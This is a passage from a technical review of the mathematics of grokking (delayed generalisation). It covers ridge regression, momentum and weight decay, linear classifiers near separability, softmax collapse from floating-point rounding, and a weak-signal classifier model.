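The general theorem does allow real learning if the features vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose one feature has variance 1 and carries the whole label, while 999 useless features have variance 0.001 each. Predicting zero now gives a test loss of 1. With the other settings kept from the default case, the student's test loss is about 0.9 after it fits the training data, because of its starting weights on the useless features. The loss ends near 0.0001, so the student has learned the rule. It reaches 0.01 after about 22,600 steps, so the delay is almost unchanged.

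Even in this example, the student learns the rule while it fits the data. The late phase uses no information from the labels, because θ⊥ would decay in the same way for any labels. Ridge regression therefore models a network that has found the rule early but still has enough noise from initialisation to dominate its predictions on new inputs. It can't represent a network that discovers the rule after fitting its training data.

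Xu and colleagues write that grokking is a consequence of training conditions, not an inherent failure of deep learning, and that avoiding it does not require a new architecture or learning algorithm. This is true for ridge regression. At α = 0.1, the default student starts with a test loss of only about 0.011, and the delay almost disappears. But if a network still has to learn the rule, removing the noise from its starting weights may not be enough.

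### Random features and two-layer networks

Xu and colleagues also tested a network with a hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU units. They trained only the output weights and left the hidden weights at their random starting values, so the model was still a linear regression on fixed features. The teacher was a single ReLU unit, which a student of this kind can only approximate. With 100 examples and λ = 0.00001, the network again generalised long after it had fitted the training data. Weaker decay delayed generalisation, fewer examples sped up fitting, and the width of the network had little effect.

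A larger initialisation scale mainly widened the gap between training and test loss and did not noticeably lengthen the delay. In this experiment, the scale multiplied the fixed hidden weights, so it changed the size of the features rather than the size of the trained weights.

The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that the student can match the teacher exactly. Without an exact match, the proof fails because making λ arbitrarily small, which guarantees a long delay in the theorem, may prevent generalisation altogether. The theorem also excludes label noise, but Xu and colleagues found that noise hardly affected the delay in a simulation with 5,000 features and 100 examples. If the features vary equally in all directions, label noise of variance σ² adds σ²/(γ − 1) to the test loss of the minimum-norm solution. With 50 features per example, this is about a fiftieth of the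 noise variance.

In a fully nonlinear test, both layers of a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units were trained on 50 examples, with η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.05. The fitting and generalisation times depended on λ, n, width and initialisation scale in qualitatively the same way as in ridge regression. But the teacher was the zero function, so the network only had to reduce its initial output to zero. The experiment shows that a nonlinear network can also be slow to forget its initial output, but it doesn't test whether the formulas apply when the network has to learn a nonzero function.

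Even for the zero teacher, Xu and colleagues have no proof for networks with trained hidden layers. The usual argument for wide networks shows that each hidden unit stays close to its starting weights, but many small changes can add up to bring the output close to zero everywhere. The argument therefore does not guarantee that the network generalises badly after fitting.

### Momentum and the form of weight decay

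The bounds of Xu and colleagues apply to plain gradient descent. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives exact rates for linear models trained with momentum, a common method that carries part of each step over into the next. The optimiser keeps a velocity v and updates

v ← βv − η(∇L(θ) + λθ), θ ← θ + v,

where the momentum β lies between 0 and 1. Weight decay enters here as the gradient of the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², a form known as L2 regularisation.

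In an unconstrained direction the gradient of the training loss is zero. Writing q_k for the weight in that direction after k steps and eliminating the velocity gives

q_{k+1} = (1 + β − ηλ)q_k − βq_{k−1}.

Solutions of the form ρᵏ must satisfy ρ² − (1 + β − ηλ)ρ + β = 0. If ηλ is below (1 − √β)², both roots are positive real numbers, and the larger one sets the late rate of decay:

ρ₀ = ½[1 + β − ηλ + √((1 + β − ηλ)² − 4β)] ≈ 1 − ηλ/(1 − β).

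The weight therefore takes about (1 − β) ln(R)/(ηλ) steps to shrink by a factor R. Momentum speeds up the decay because each push from the penalty continues to act in later steps, which multiplies its total effect by 1 + β + β² + … = 1/(1 − β). At β = 0.9, generalisation in the default case of Xu and colleagues would take about 2,200 steps instead of 22,500.

Decoupled weight decay shrinks the weights directly and leaves the penalty out of the velocity:

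v ← βv − η∇L(θ), θ ← θ + v − ηλθ.

Under decoupled weight decay, the velocity in an unconstrained direction dies out, and the weight is multiplied by 1 − ηλ at each step regardless of momentum. Coupled and decoupled decay are identical in plain gradient descent. With momentum, Kim predicts that generalisation takes 1/(1 − β) times as long under decoupled decay as under coupled decay, or ten times as long at β = 0.9. Momentum still speeds up fitting, so under decoupled decay it lengthens the delay relative to the fitting time. If a paper reports η and λ but not the momentum and the form of weight decay, the predicted delay is therefore uncertain by a large factor.

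In a simulation with β = 0.95, η = 0.05 and λ = 0.002, the slow weights shrank by 0.208% per step under L2 regularisation and by 0.010% under decoupled decay, as predicted. The approximate formula gives 0.200% for the L2 rate, so using the exact root makes a small difference even here. Over 36 combinations of λ, η and β, the exact root matched the measured rates to within 0.01%. The simulated model satisfies every assumption of the theory, so this agreement confirms the algebra but doesn't test whether the theory applies to other networks.

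Kim also separates unconstrained directions that affect predictions on new inputs from those that affect no predictions. The simulated model had 60 weights, 20 input dimensions and 8 training examples. The data constrained 8 directions, 12 affected predictions only on new inputs, and 40 affected no predictions. Weight decay shrinks the components in both unconstrained groups at the same rate, but only the group of 12 contributes to the slow fall of the test loss. The total weight norm can therefore be a poor guide to how far generalisation has progressed.

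This separation suggests a way to test the cause of the delay. Multiplying the weights in the group of 12 and their velocities by a factor R, after the model has fitted its data, should leave the training predictions unchanged but postpone generalisation by ln(R)/(−ln ρ₀) steps. In the simulation, a tenfold increase postponed generalisation by about 1,100 steps and changed the training predictions only by rounding error.

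After fitting, the test loss can drop below its final value before rising back to it. In this phase, the test loss minus its final value has the form Aρ₀ᵏ + Bρ₀²ᵏ, where B is never negative but A can have either sign. A is usually non-zero when the teacher has weights in the unconstrained directions. If the student's starting weights happen to point the same way as the teacher's, A is negative and the drop occurs, so stopping at the right moment would give a lower test loss than training to the end.

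The theory assumes that every step uses the full training set, and it doesn't cover optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient separately for each weight. The amount of data affects only how many directions are unconstrained and how large the starting weights are in those directions, not the decay rate. For nonlinear networks, Kim proves only a local version, which holds near a solution as long as the features change little. In a small modular addition network, the generalisation time still scaled as (1 − β)/(ηλ), even though the features kept changing during the delay.

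## Linear classification near the limit of separability

Linear regression minimises the squared error, which leaves nothing to improve once the model fits every training example exactly. Classifiers usually minimise the cross-entropy, which never reaches zero, so their weights keep changing after they classify every training example correctly, even without weight decay, though more and more slowly.

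### Margins and fading gradients

A linear classifier with weights w outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of w·x. A training set with labels yᵢ = ±1 is linearly separable if some w classifies every example correctly, meaning yᵢw·xᵢ > 0 for all i. The margin of such a w is the smallest value of yᵢw·xᵢ/‖w‖, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. Doubling w changes neither the outputs nor the margin. As *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains, standard bounds imply that classifiers with a large margin generalise well.

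For two classes the cross-entropy of an example is ln(1 + e^(−u)), where u = yw·x. Its slope has size 1/(1 + e^u), or about e^(−u) when u is large. With a single training example of length 1, gradient descent late in training follows

du/dt = ηe^(−u), so u(t) = ln(ηt + e^(u(0))).

The loss falls roughly as 1/(ηt), while u grows as the logarithm of time, so each increase of u by 1 takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before.

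Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the general version. For almost every separable training set, gradient descent without weight decay follows

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector with yᵢŵ·xᵢ ≥ 1 for all i, and ρ(t) stays bounded. This ŵ points in the direction with the largest possible margin. It emerges because the examples nearest the boundary have the largest gradients, and late in training these outweigh all the others.

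The direction of w approaches that of ŵ with an error of order 1/ln t, while the training loss falls as 1/t. Halving the error in direction therefore requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) finds that losses with exponential tails already have the optimal rate of margin convergence, so changing the loss function does not remove this slowness.

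Accuracy depends only on the direction of w, but the test loss also depends on its length. If ŵ misclassifies a test example, the loss on that example grows as ln t. The test loss can therefore rise while the margin is still improving, and Soudry and colleagues argue that continued training can help even then.

### A boundary that moves into a gap

A classifier can also generalise late under the squared loss. In *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, Žunkovič and Ilievski (2024) solve two models in which a gap separates the classes. The test error therefore drops to exactly zero when the decision boundary enters the gap.

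In the first model the inputs are single numbers. Positive examples lie at x ≥ g with density e^(−(x−g)), and negative examples are their mirror image. The training set contains N examples of each class. The classifier outputs the sign of x − b, and the threshold b is its only parameter. Training minimises the average of ½(x − b − y)² plus the weight-decay penalty λb²/2. The labels cancel because the classes are equally large, which leaves

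db/dt = x̄ − (1 + λ)b,

where x̄ is the mean of all the training inputs and time is in units of 1/η. The solution is

b(t) = b∞ + (b(0) − b∞)e^(−(1+λ)t), with b∞ = x̄/(1 + λ).

Suppose b starts far to the right. The training error vanishes when b passes x_min, the smallest positive training input, and the test error vanishes when b reaches g. Solving for the two times and subtracting gives

delay = ln((x_min − b∞)/(g − b∞)) / (1 + λ).

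The result does not depend on the starting value b(0). The delay is long if b∞ lies barely inside the gap, and the test error never reaches zero if b∞ lies outside it.

Žunkovič and Ilievski give an example with N = 10, g = 1, x̄ = 0.7, b(0) = 21 and no weight decay. The smallest of ten positive inputs is about 1.1 on average, so the classifier fits its data at time 3.9 and generalises at time 4.2. They produce a longer delay by moving the positive training inputs five units to the right and the negative ones five units to the left. This does not change x̄, but b now passes x_min at about time 1.3, so the delay grows from 0.3 to 2.9. But the shifted training set no longer resembles the test data, and they acknowledge that typical training sets show no grokking in either model.

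What they call the grokking probability is the chance that the final test error is zero, with or without a delay. In this model it is the chance that |x̄| is less than g′ = g(1 + λ). For N = 2 it equals

1 − (1 + 2g′)e^(−4g′),

which is about 20% at g′ = 0.1 and 95% at g′ = 1. The delay itself varies between random training sets. It exceeds a large value t only if b∞ falls within a distance proportional to e^(−(1+λ)t) of the edge of the gap, so long delays are exponentially rare.

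An L1 penalty, which is a constant κ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, changes g′ to g(1 + λ) + κ. When the gap is very small, weight decay therefore hardly improves the chance of generalising, but an L1 penalty still does.

The second model has D-dimensional inputs. Each class fills a ball of radius 1, and the centres of the balls lie at distance g > 1 on either side of the origin along the first axis. The classifier outputs the sign of w·x, and its test error is zero when the boundary plane misses both balls, which requires gw₁ ≥ ‖w‖. Just before that, the plane cuts a thin cap of height h off each ball. The base of the cap has a radius proportional to √h, so its volume is proportional to h^((D−1)/2) · h. Since h shrinks at a steady rate near the end,

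test error ∝ (t_gen − t)^((D+1)/2).

Physicists call such a power a critical exponent. It is 1 in the one-dimensional model but large in high dimensions, so in high dimensions the test error approaches zero gradually, unlike the abrupt transitions grokking is known for.

With many training examples, w₁ settles quickly and the other weights, w⊥, decay at the slow rate λ + 1/(D + 2). The initial weights determine whether generalisation comes in the fast phase or the slow one, so the distribution of delays has two parts. In the slow phase the delay is the same for every start. Typical training inputs lie near the surface of their ball and almost level with its centre, so the classifier gets them right once ‖w⊥‖ < gw₁. To get the whole ball right, it needs ‖w⊥‖ ≤ √(g² − 1)w₁. The time between these two points is

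delay = ln(g²/(g² − 1)) / (2(λ + 1/(D + 2))).

(The published formula has g⁴ instead of g² because the equation for the slow phase omits a factor.) Stronger weight decay shortens this delay, and more dimensions lengthen it.

Žunkovič and Ilievski compared the ball model with a linear classifier trained on fixed random features of a cellular automaton, in which each cell's next state depends on its current state and its two neighbours' states. The delays mostly had two peaks, as predicted, but stronger weight decay often lengthened them.

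The measured exponents were between 0.72 and 0.86. In two of the three cases they found an effective dimension of D = 3, for which the formula gives an exponent of 2. They attribute the difference to examples crowding towards the edge of each class. If the density there rises as r^(−ξ), where r is the distance from the edge, the exponent drops to (D + 1 − 2ξ)/2. The support for this corrected exponent is weak. Their estimates of ξ give exponents of about 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, compared with measured averages of 0.85, 0.75 and 0.84. All three estimates of ξ also exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability density and outside the range the derivation allows.

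### A rule with a single answer

*Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai, 2025) describes a linear classifier that generalises late on typical training data. The original data has two classes, at +μ and −μ along one axis, with random noise along d other axes. Multiplying every input by its label turns the useful coordinate into a constant, which acts as a bias, and gives all examples the same label, so the model has to learn a constant answer. The remaining inputs xᵢ are d-dimensional normal vectors with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, where σ measures the noise relative to the distance between the original classes. Every label is −1, and the model computes f(x) = S·x + b.

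A memorising solution uses S to push the particular noise vectors in the training set to the negative side. A generalising solution relies on b, which lowers the output for every input. The test accuracy is

Φ(−b/(σ‖S‖)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Perfect generalisation therefore requires −b to become infinitely large compared with ‖S‖.

Late in training the logistic loss behaves like the exponential loss e^(f(x)), for which gradient flow gives

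dS/dt = −(η/n)e^b Σᵢ e^(S·xᵢ)xᵢ and db/dt = −(η/n)e^b Σᵢ e^(S·xᵢ).

The common factor e^b slows both equations equally, so it affects the speed of S but not its path. S follows the path it would take if there were no bias and training minimised Σᵢ e^(S·xᵢ). The outcome depends on whether some S satisfies S·xᵢ < 0 for every training input. If one does, Beck and colleagues call the training set separable from the origin.

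If the training set is separable, −b and ‖S‖ both grow indefinitely in proportion to ln t, and the test accuracy approaches Φ(1/(σM)), where M is the largest margin that S can achieve without a bias. If it is not separable, every direction of S raises the output on some training example, so the sum has a minimum at a finite S∞. Only b continues to change, roughly as −ln t, and the test accuracy approaches 100%.

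A counting argument known as Wendel's theorem gives the probability of separability. Flipping the sign of an input does not change its probability, so all 2ⁿ patterns of signs are equally likely. The n planes perpendicular to the inputs divide the space of possible S into regions, one for each separable pattern. Counting the regions gives

P(separable) = 2^(−(n−1)) Σₖ C(n − 1, k), for k from 0 to d − 1,

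where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. This is the chance of fewer than d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For large n it jumps from 0 to 1 at d = n/2, so the critical dimension ratio is γ = ½, whereas in regression the delay diverges at γ = 1. In smaller training sets the jump is blurred. With n = 400 and γ = 0.45, about 2% of training sets are separable, and with n = 4,000 and γ = 0.495 about 26% are.

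Just below γ = ½, the training set is almost separable, and S∞ is finite but very large. The model reaches 95% test accuracy only when −b exceeds 1.64σ‖S∞‖. Since −b grows as the logarithm of time, reaching that accuracy takes a time exponential in σ‖S∞‖.

In simulations with n = 40,000, σ = 5 and η = 0.01, Beck and colleagues saw a long delay only when γ was slightly below ½. The test loss first rose, because S grew while b was still small, and then fell. This is grokking in the loss, which therefore requires neither weight decay nor feature learning. Linear regression without weight decay never shows it.

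### Two training points

The mechanism appears even with one input dimension and two training points, x₁ = −σ and x₂ = σ(1 − 2γ). Here γ is a parameter that stands in for the dimension ratio of the full model. For γ < ½ the points lie on opposite sides of the origin, so no S can make both outputs negative when b = 0.

Write δ = 1 − 2γ and s = σS. Without a bias, training minimises e^(−s) + e^(δs). Setting the derivative to zero gives e^(−s) = δe^(δs), so

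s∞ = ln(1/δ)/(1 + δ).

This limit grows without bound as γ approaches ½, but only logarithmically. If σ is large, s reaches its limit before b has moved much. From then on db/dt = −ηAe^b, where A = ½(e^(−s∞) + e^(δs∞)) is close to ½, and with b(0) = 0 the solution is

b(t) = −ln(1 + ηAt).

The model fits both points once −b exceeds δs∞ and reaches 95% test accuracy once −b exceeds 1.64s∞. For small δ, the time to reach 95% test accuracy is about (2/η)δ^(−1.64). The table gives both times for η = 0.01, counted from when s has settled.

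| γ | s∞ | Steps to fit both points | Steps to 95% test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2.1 | 34 | 4,500 |
| 0.495 | 4.6 | 9 | 340,000 |
| 0.4995 | 6.9 | 1 | 17 million |

Beck and colleagues measure the delay by the loss instead. The exponential test loss is e^(b + s∞²/2), so close to γ = ½ the ratio of generalisation time to fitting time is about 2e^(½ln²δ). This grows faster than any power of 1/δ and equals about 80,000 at γ = 0.495. But the exponential loss greatly exaggerates the penalty for wrong answers, so the formula holds only for extremely small thresholds. Beck and colleagues checked it at 10⁻⁵⁰. With a threshold of 0.1 on the ordinary cross-entropy, the ratio at γ = 0.495 is only several hundred, which is still a long delay. When the training loss reaches 0.1, the test loss is above 1.2, compared with 0.69 for a model with zero weights.

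Grokking requires strong noise as well as γ close to ½. In the two-point model, s settles before b moves only if σ² is much larger than 1/δ. With weaker noise, b can grow first and the model generalises without much delay. With Adam, however, Beck and colleagues saw clear grokking even at σ = 1, including an initial plateau at 50% test accuracy that plain gradient descent did not produce. They suggest that Adam speeds up S relative to b because S has many components.

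Perfect generalisation also depends on the useful coordinate being free of noise. When the two original classes were spread out along that axis, with a standard deviation of a quarter or half of μ, test accuracy ended below 100% and the test loss eventually rose again.

Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking in general occurs near critical points of this kind, where the memorising solution is only slightly unstable. This would fit Power and colleagues' observation that the delay grows steeply as the training set shrinks towards the minimum needed. But not every kind of grokking requires a nearby critical point. In ridge regression, weight decay produces a delay of order 1/(ηλ) even with a hundred features per training example, far from any threshold of separability.

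### When rounding stops the training

A model with a slowly growing bias eventually generalises only if the computer can represent the bias's ever smaller changes. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that rounding can stop a network trained without regularisation from generalising. They worked mainly with addition modulo 113, using a one-layer transformer and a network with two hidden layers of 200 units.

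Such a classifier computes a score, or logit, z_k for each class k, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities e^(z_k)/Σⱼe^(z_j). Once every training example is classified correctly, multiplying all the logits by a constant above 1 lowers the cross-entropy without changing any prediction. In a network without bias terms, scaling up all the weights together has this effect, just as growth in ‖w‖ does in logistic regression. Prieto and colleagues call this naïve loss minimisation. After their networks had fitted the data, the weight updates pointed largely in this direction, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers.

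The usual 32-bit number format has 24 binary digits of precision, so adding anything below about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 leaves it at 1. So when the correct logit exceeds all the others by about 17, the sum in the softmax rounds to its largest term, and the computed loss and the gradient for the correct class are exactly zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. It requires a lead of about 37 with 64-bit numbers and about 8 with 16-bit numbers.

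With training sets of intermediate size, test accuracy began to rise without weight decay, then stopped when collapse set in. Collapse came earliest with 16-bit numbers, then with 32-bit, then with 64-bit. With 40% of the addition table, it came before test accuracy had improved at all, even with 64-bit numbers. In a separate run, Prieto and colleagues switched off the gradients for the correct classes at epoch 6,000, when the network was about to generalise. The network stopped improving, much as it does under real collapse.

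Their first remedy, StableMax, replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that equals x + 1 for x ≥ 0 and 1/(1 − x) for x < 0. With it, the two-hidden-layer network grokked without weight decay on the same 40% of the addition table. Its weight norm increased substantially during training, so a falling norm is not necessary for grokking. Besides avoiding rounding, StableMax makes the loss fall as a power of the logits instead of exponentially. Gradients therefore shrink more slowly, and the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, which assumes an exponential tail, no longer applies. The comparison of number formats is therefore clearer evidence that rounding is the cause.

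The second remedy, ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient that points along the weights. With g the gradient of the loss, each step is

θ ← θ − η(g − (θ·g/‖θ‖²)θ).

A transformer trained in this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 iterations, with almost no delay after fitting the training data. On modular addition, ⊥Grad generalised faster than the best weight decay setting they tried. This supports their view that growth along the direction of the weights delays generalisation and that weight decay helps by opposing this growth.

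The remedies helped little on larger tasks. The table gives test accuracy, with validation accuracy for ImageNet and top-5 accuracy for the language task. The image models were ResNet-18s and the language model was GPT2-small, all trained with Prieto and colleagues' standard settings.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 87.2% | 60.0% | 69.3% | 60.5% |
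| StableMax | 87.0% | 60.6% | 65.9% | 51.9% |
| ⊥Grad | 87.2% | 62.7% | 69.0% | 59.6% |

Rounding undermines any prediction that relies on unlimited training with the cross-entropy and no weight decay. One such prediction is convergence to the maximum margin, both for linear classifiers and for the nonlinear networks covered by later theorems. Plain gradient descent has a second rounding problem, because an update that is too small leaves the stored weight unchanged. Prieto and colleagues observed many such lost updates and could not produce grokking with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. In the last row of the two-point table, updates in 32-bit arithmetic would stop changing b at about b = −9.3. Test accuracy would then stay at about 91%, although the exact solution approaches 100%.

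Prieto and colleagues found that without regularisation, no choice of output scale made their cross-entropy networks generalise. This is also a problem for the account of grokking as a transition from lazy to rich training, which predicts that a larger scale delays generalisation. They attribute earlier reports of grokking without regularisation, including those by Kumar and colleagues and by Lyu and colleagues, to the squared loss, under which logits that grow too large overshoot their targets. Softmax collapse can't fully explain the failures, though, because networks with more than one hidden layer failed to generalise in the same settings even with the squared loss, which involves no softmax.

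Predictions that include weight decay are safer, since weight decay limits the growth of the logits. An L1 penalty may be a poor substitute, despite its advantage in the models of Žunkovič and Ilievski. When the weight vector grows along its own direction, the largest weights grow most, but an L1 penalty shrinks all weights by the same amount. Prieto and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier experiments with transformers found no grokking under L1 penalties.

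## One useful feature among many useless ones

The useful weight in Beck and colleagues' classifier grows slowly because the gradients of the logistic loss shrink during training. Gning and Dohmatob train a classifier on the squared error instead, and its useful weight grows slowly because the useful feature is weak. Their formula for the generalisation time holds with or without weight decay. It also gives an upper limit on weight decay, beyond which the classifier fits its training data but never generalises.

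### The data and the equations

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One input feature equals sy, where s is the signal strength, and the other d features form a vector z of independent standard normal noise. However small s is, the first feature alone determines the label. The classifier outputs the sign of

f(x) = uv·sy + w·z,

where u, v and the d entries of w are the parameters. Training minimises the squared error, with the usual factor of ½, plus the penalty (λ/2)(u² + v² + ‖w‖²).

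Let c = suv be the useful coefficient, so that f(x) = cy + w·z. On a new input the noise term has standard deviation ‖w‖, and test accuracy is Φ(c/‖w‖), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Perfect predictions require c = 1 and w = 0.

In a finite training set, the noise features correlate with the labels by chance. Let a = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢzᵢ be these correlations and Σ the covariance matrix of the noise features over the training set. If u and v start equal, gradient flow gives

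dw/dt = (1 − c)a − (Σ + λI)w,

dc/dt = 2(sh − λ)c, with h = 1 − c − a·w.

Here h is the average amount by which the output falls short of the correct label. When s and λ are small, c changes much more slowly than w.

### Fast fitting, slow learning

In the fast phase, c barely changes and w approaches (1 − c) times the least-squares fit of the labels to the noise. When there are fewer noise features than examples, this fit explains a share γ = d/n of the labels by chance. Then h ≈ (1 − γ)(1 − c) and ‖w‖ ≈ (1 − c)√(γ/(1 − γ)).

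If c is still close to zero, the training accuracy at the end of this phase is Φ(√(γ/(1 − γ))), which is 84% at γ = 0.5 and 99.9% at γ = 0.9. It exceeds 95% only when γ is above 0.73. With fewer noise features per example, the classifier can't fit its data until it has learned some of the useful feature, so there is little grokking. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a related pattern in deep linear networks that can't memorise their data. The training error plateaus with the test error well above it, and later both fall abruptly. The paper counts this as grokking, although the network hasn't fitted its data before the errors fall.

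Substituting the settled value of h into the equation for c gives the slow phase:

dc/dt = 2s(1 − γ)c(1 − β − c), with β = λ/(s(1 − γ)).

The constant β is the effective weight decay, not a momentum coefficient. The equation describes logistic growth, so c first grows exponentially and then levels off at 1 − β. As c grows, w shrinks in proportion to 1 − c, even without weight decay, because the useful feature leaves less for the noise features to fit. Gning and Dohmatob suggest that the transition from lazy to rich training may reflect a similar separation between fast and slow variables.

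The test accuracy reaches 95% when c/(1 − c) = 1.64√(γ/(1 − γ)). Let c₉₅ be the solution of this equation and c₀ the starting value of c. Solving the logistic equation gives

t_gen ≈ ln[c₉₅(1 − β − c₀) / (c₀(1 − β − c₉₅))] / (2s(1 − γ)(1 − β)).

Without weight decay, halving the signal strength doubles this time if c₀ stays the same.

### A worked case

With γ = 0.9 and s = 0.01, 95% test accuracy requires c₉₅ ≈ 0.83. If c starts at 0.1 and there is no weight decay, the formula gives t_gen ≈ 1,900 in gradient-flow time, or about 3,800 steps at the learning rate of 0.5 that Gning and Dohmatob use for gradient descent. Under their equations for the fast phase, training accuracy reaches 95% at about time 2 if w starts with norm 1, so generalisation takes several hundred times as long as fitting.

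Doubling the number of examples while keeping the same noise features lowers γ to 0.45. The delay almost disappears, as the generalisation time drops to about 240 and the fitting time rises to about 110. Fitting takes longer because the classifier can no longer fit its data without the useful feature.

A smaller c₀ lengthens the delay logarithmically, as simulations by Gning and Dohmatob confirm. In ridge regression, by contrast, larger starting weights lengthen the delay. The theory keeps c₀ fixed as s goes to zero, so u and v must start at ever larger values. At s = 0.01, c₀ = 0.1 means u = v ≈ 3.2. Starting from u = v = 1 instead gives c₀ = 0.01 and a generalisation time of about 3,100.

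The formula also uses 1 − γ for the share of the labels that the noise features leave unexplained, but this is only the average over training sets. In the main simulations, with 400 examples and 360 noise features, the share's standard deviation is 21% of its mean, and the predicted time varies by about as much. In another simulation, with 10,000 examples and 8,000 noise features, the standard deviation is 3% of the mean.

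### Weight decay that prevents generalisation

The useful coefficient can't exceed 1 − β in the slow phase, so test accuracy never reaches 95% if β > 1 − c₉₅. In the worked case, this limit is β ≈ 0.17, or λ ≈ 0.00017. The table shows the formulas' predictions above and below this limit.

| λ | β | Final useful coefficient | Final test accuracy | Time to 95% test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 1,900 |
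| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 99.9% | 2,500 |
| 0.00015 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 97% | 3,400 |
| 0.0002 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 91% | never |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0 | 50% | never |

With λ = 0.001, the classifier still fits its training data through the noise features, but its test accuracy ends at chance. Simulations by Gning and Dohmatob show the same failure. When they raised s to 0.1, β fell to 0.1 at the same λ, and the classifier generalised.

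Weight decay is so harmful here because the useful weight is a product. The smallest penalty (λ/2)(u² + v²) that achieves a given c is (λ/s)|c|, which is an L1 penalty on the useful coefficient. Increasing c from zero therefore adds λ/s per unit to the penalty, and for a weak feature this can exceed the reduction in training loss. The penalty on a noise weight is quadratic, so the first small increase in that weight adds almost no penalty.

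*Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022) finds a similar threshold in linear networks with one hidden layer. The transition occurs exactly when weight decay exceeds the correlation between input and label, and plain linear regression has no such transition. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, the useful feature's correlation with the label is s. The threshold β = 1 corresponds to λ = s(1 − γ), which is lower than s because the noise features already explain a share γ of the labels.

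Weight decay also affects the delay in the opposite way to ridge regression, where halving λ doubles the generalisation time. Here, halving λ shortens it, and generalisation comes soonest with no weight decay. Sweeping λ can therefore help identify which mechanism delays generalisation in a given network.

When γ is below 1, the model has three possible outcomes. If β is below the limit, the classifier generalises in the fast phase when c₀ exceeds c₉₅ and in the slow phase when c₀ is smaller. Generalising in the slow phase counts as grokking if γ is large enough for the classifier to fit the training data early. If β is above the limit and c₀ is below c₉₅, the classifier never reaches the target.

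### As many noise features as examples

Near γ = 1 the noise fit has a very large norm, about 1/√(1 − γ), so learning most of the useful coefficient is no longer enough. The remaining gap 1 − c must shrink to the order of √(1 − γ). Without weight decay it shrinks late in training as e^(−2s(1−γ)t), which adds a delay of about

ln(1/(1 − γ)) / (4s(1 − γ)).

In Levi and colleagues' linear regression, the delay grows faster near γ = 1, as 1/(1 − γ)² times a logarithm. Gning and Dohmatob's formula holds only if s is much smaller than (1 − γ)². With a stronger signal, the slowest noise weights take as long to settle as the useful coefficient, and the fast and slow phases merge.

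With 400 examples, 395 noise features and s = 0.01, the limit on weight decay also drops to about 0.000008, twenty times lower than at γ = 0.9. At λ = 0.00001 the useful coefficient would end at 0.92, but test accuracy would be only about 90%. These values are rough, because with only five more examples than noise features, the share of the labels left unexplained varies by 63% between training sets. There is also less evidence for the formula near γ = 1 than there appears to be, because one of Gning and Dohmatob's supporting simulations apparently uses 2,000 examples and 1,800 noise features, which gives γ = 0.9.

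Above γ = 1, the noise features alone can fit every label. After the fast phase, h is close to zero and almost nothing pushes c upwards. c then stops changing unless there is weight decay, which shrinks it to zero and brings the test accuracy to 50%.

Xu and colleagues show that the number of examples ridge regression needs depends on the norms of the features and the teacher, not on the number of dimensions, so it can generalise in this regime. The failure here comes from the weak signal. Gning and Dohmatob derive the exact stationary point, and for small λ its coefficient on the useful feature is positive whenever s > γ − 1, even when γ > 1. At γ = 1.5, a signal strength of about 1.7 would be enough for 95% test accuracy. In the earlier ridge example with one useful feature and 999 useless ones, the useful feature was about 32 times as strong as each useless one, so s ≈ 32.

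### Adding random inputs

If useless features cause the delay, adding more of them should lengthen it. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, tested this on six arithmetic tasks modulo 7, such as addition and division. They appended up to 40 random bits to each input and trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. The delay between 95% training accuracy and 95% validation accuracy grew roughly exponentially with the number of added bits, with a correlation of 0.92 between the logarithm of the delay and the number of bits.

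Gning and Dohmatob's model also predicts a longer delay, but one that grows as 1/(1 − d/n), apart from a logarithmic factor, and diverges at d = n. Both this curve and the exponential bend upwards, and Miller and colleagues fitted only the exponential. Their network could also combine the random bits with each other and with the real inputs, so it had more useless features available for memorising than the number of added bits.

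They also found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which base their predictions on how similar inputs are. They did not test whether the delay in these models grows with the number of useless inputs, and two of the three Gaussian processes grokked without having any. The linear model had to learn the sign of a number x from two training points, with x², x³ and sin(100x) as useless inputs. It grokked clearly only when its starting weights strongly favoured those inputs. Without weight decay, it had not generalised after a million epochs. That failure fits the theory of ridge regression, because the model has four weights and only two examples.

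One of the Gaussian processes had to learn the parity of three bits hidden among 37 random inputs. During training it became less sensitive to the random inputs and more sensitive to the three relevant ones. It did not grok when Miller and colleagues removed the complexity penalty from its training objective.

### Sparse parity and the discovery of features

Gning and Dohmatob designed their model with sparse parity in mind. In this task, each input is a string of bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of a few of them, whose positions the network has to find. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) used 40 bits, three of them relevant, and 1,000 training examples. The network had one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units and grokked in both accuracy and loss.

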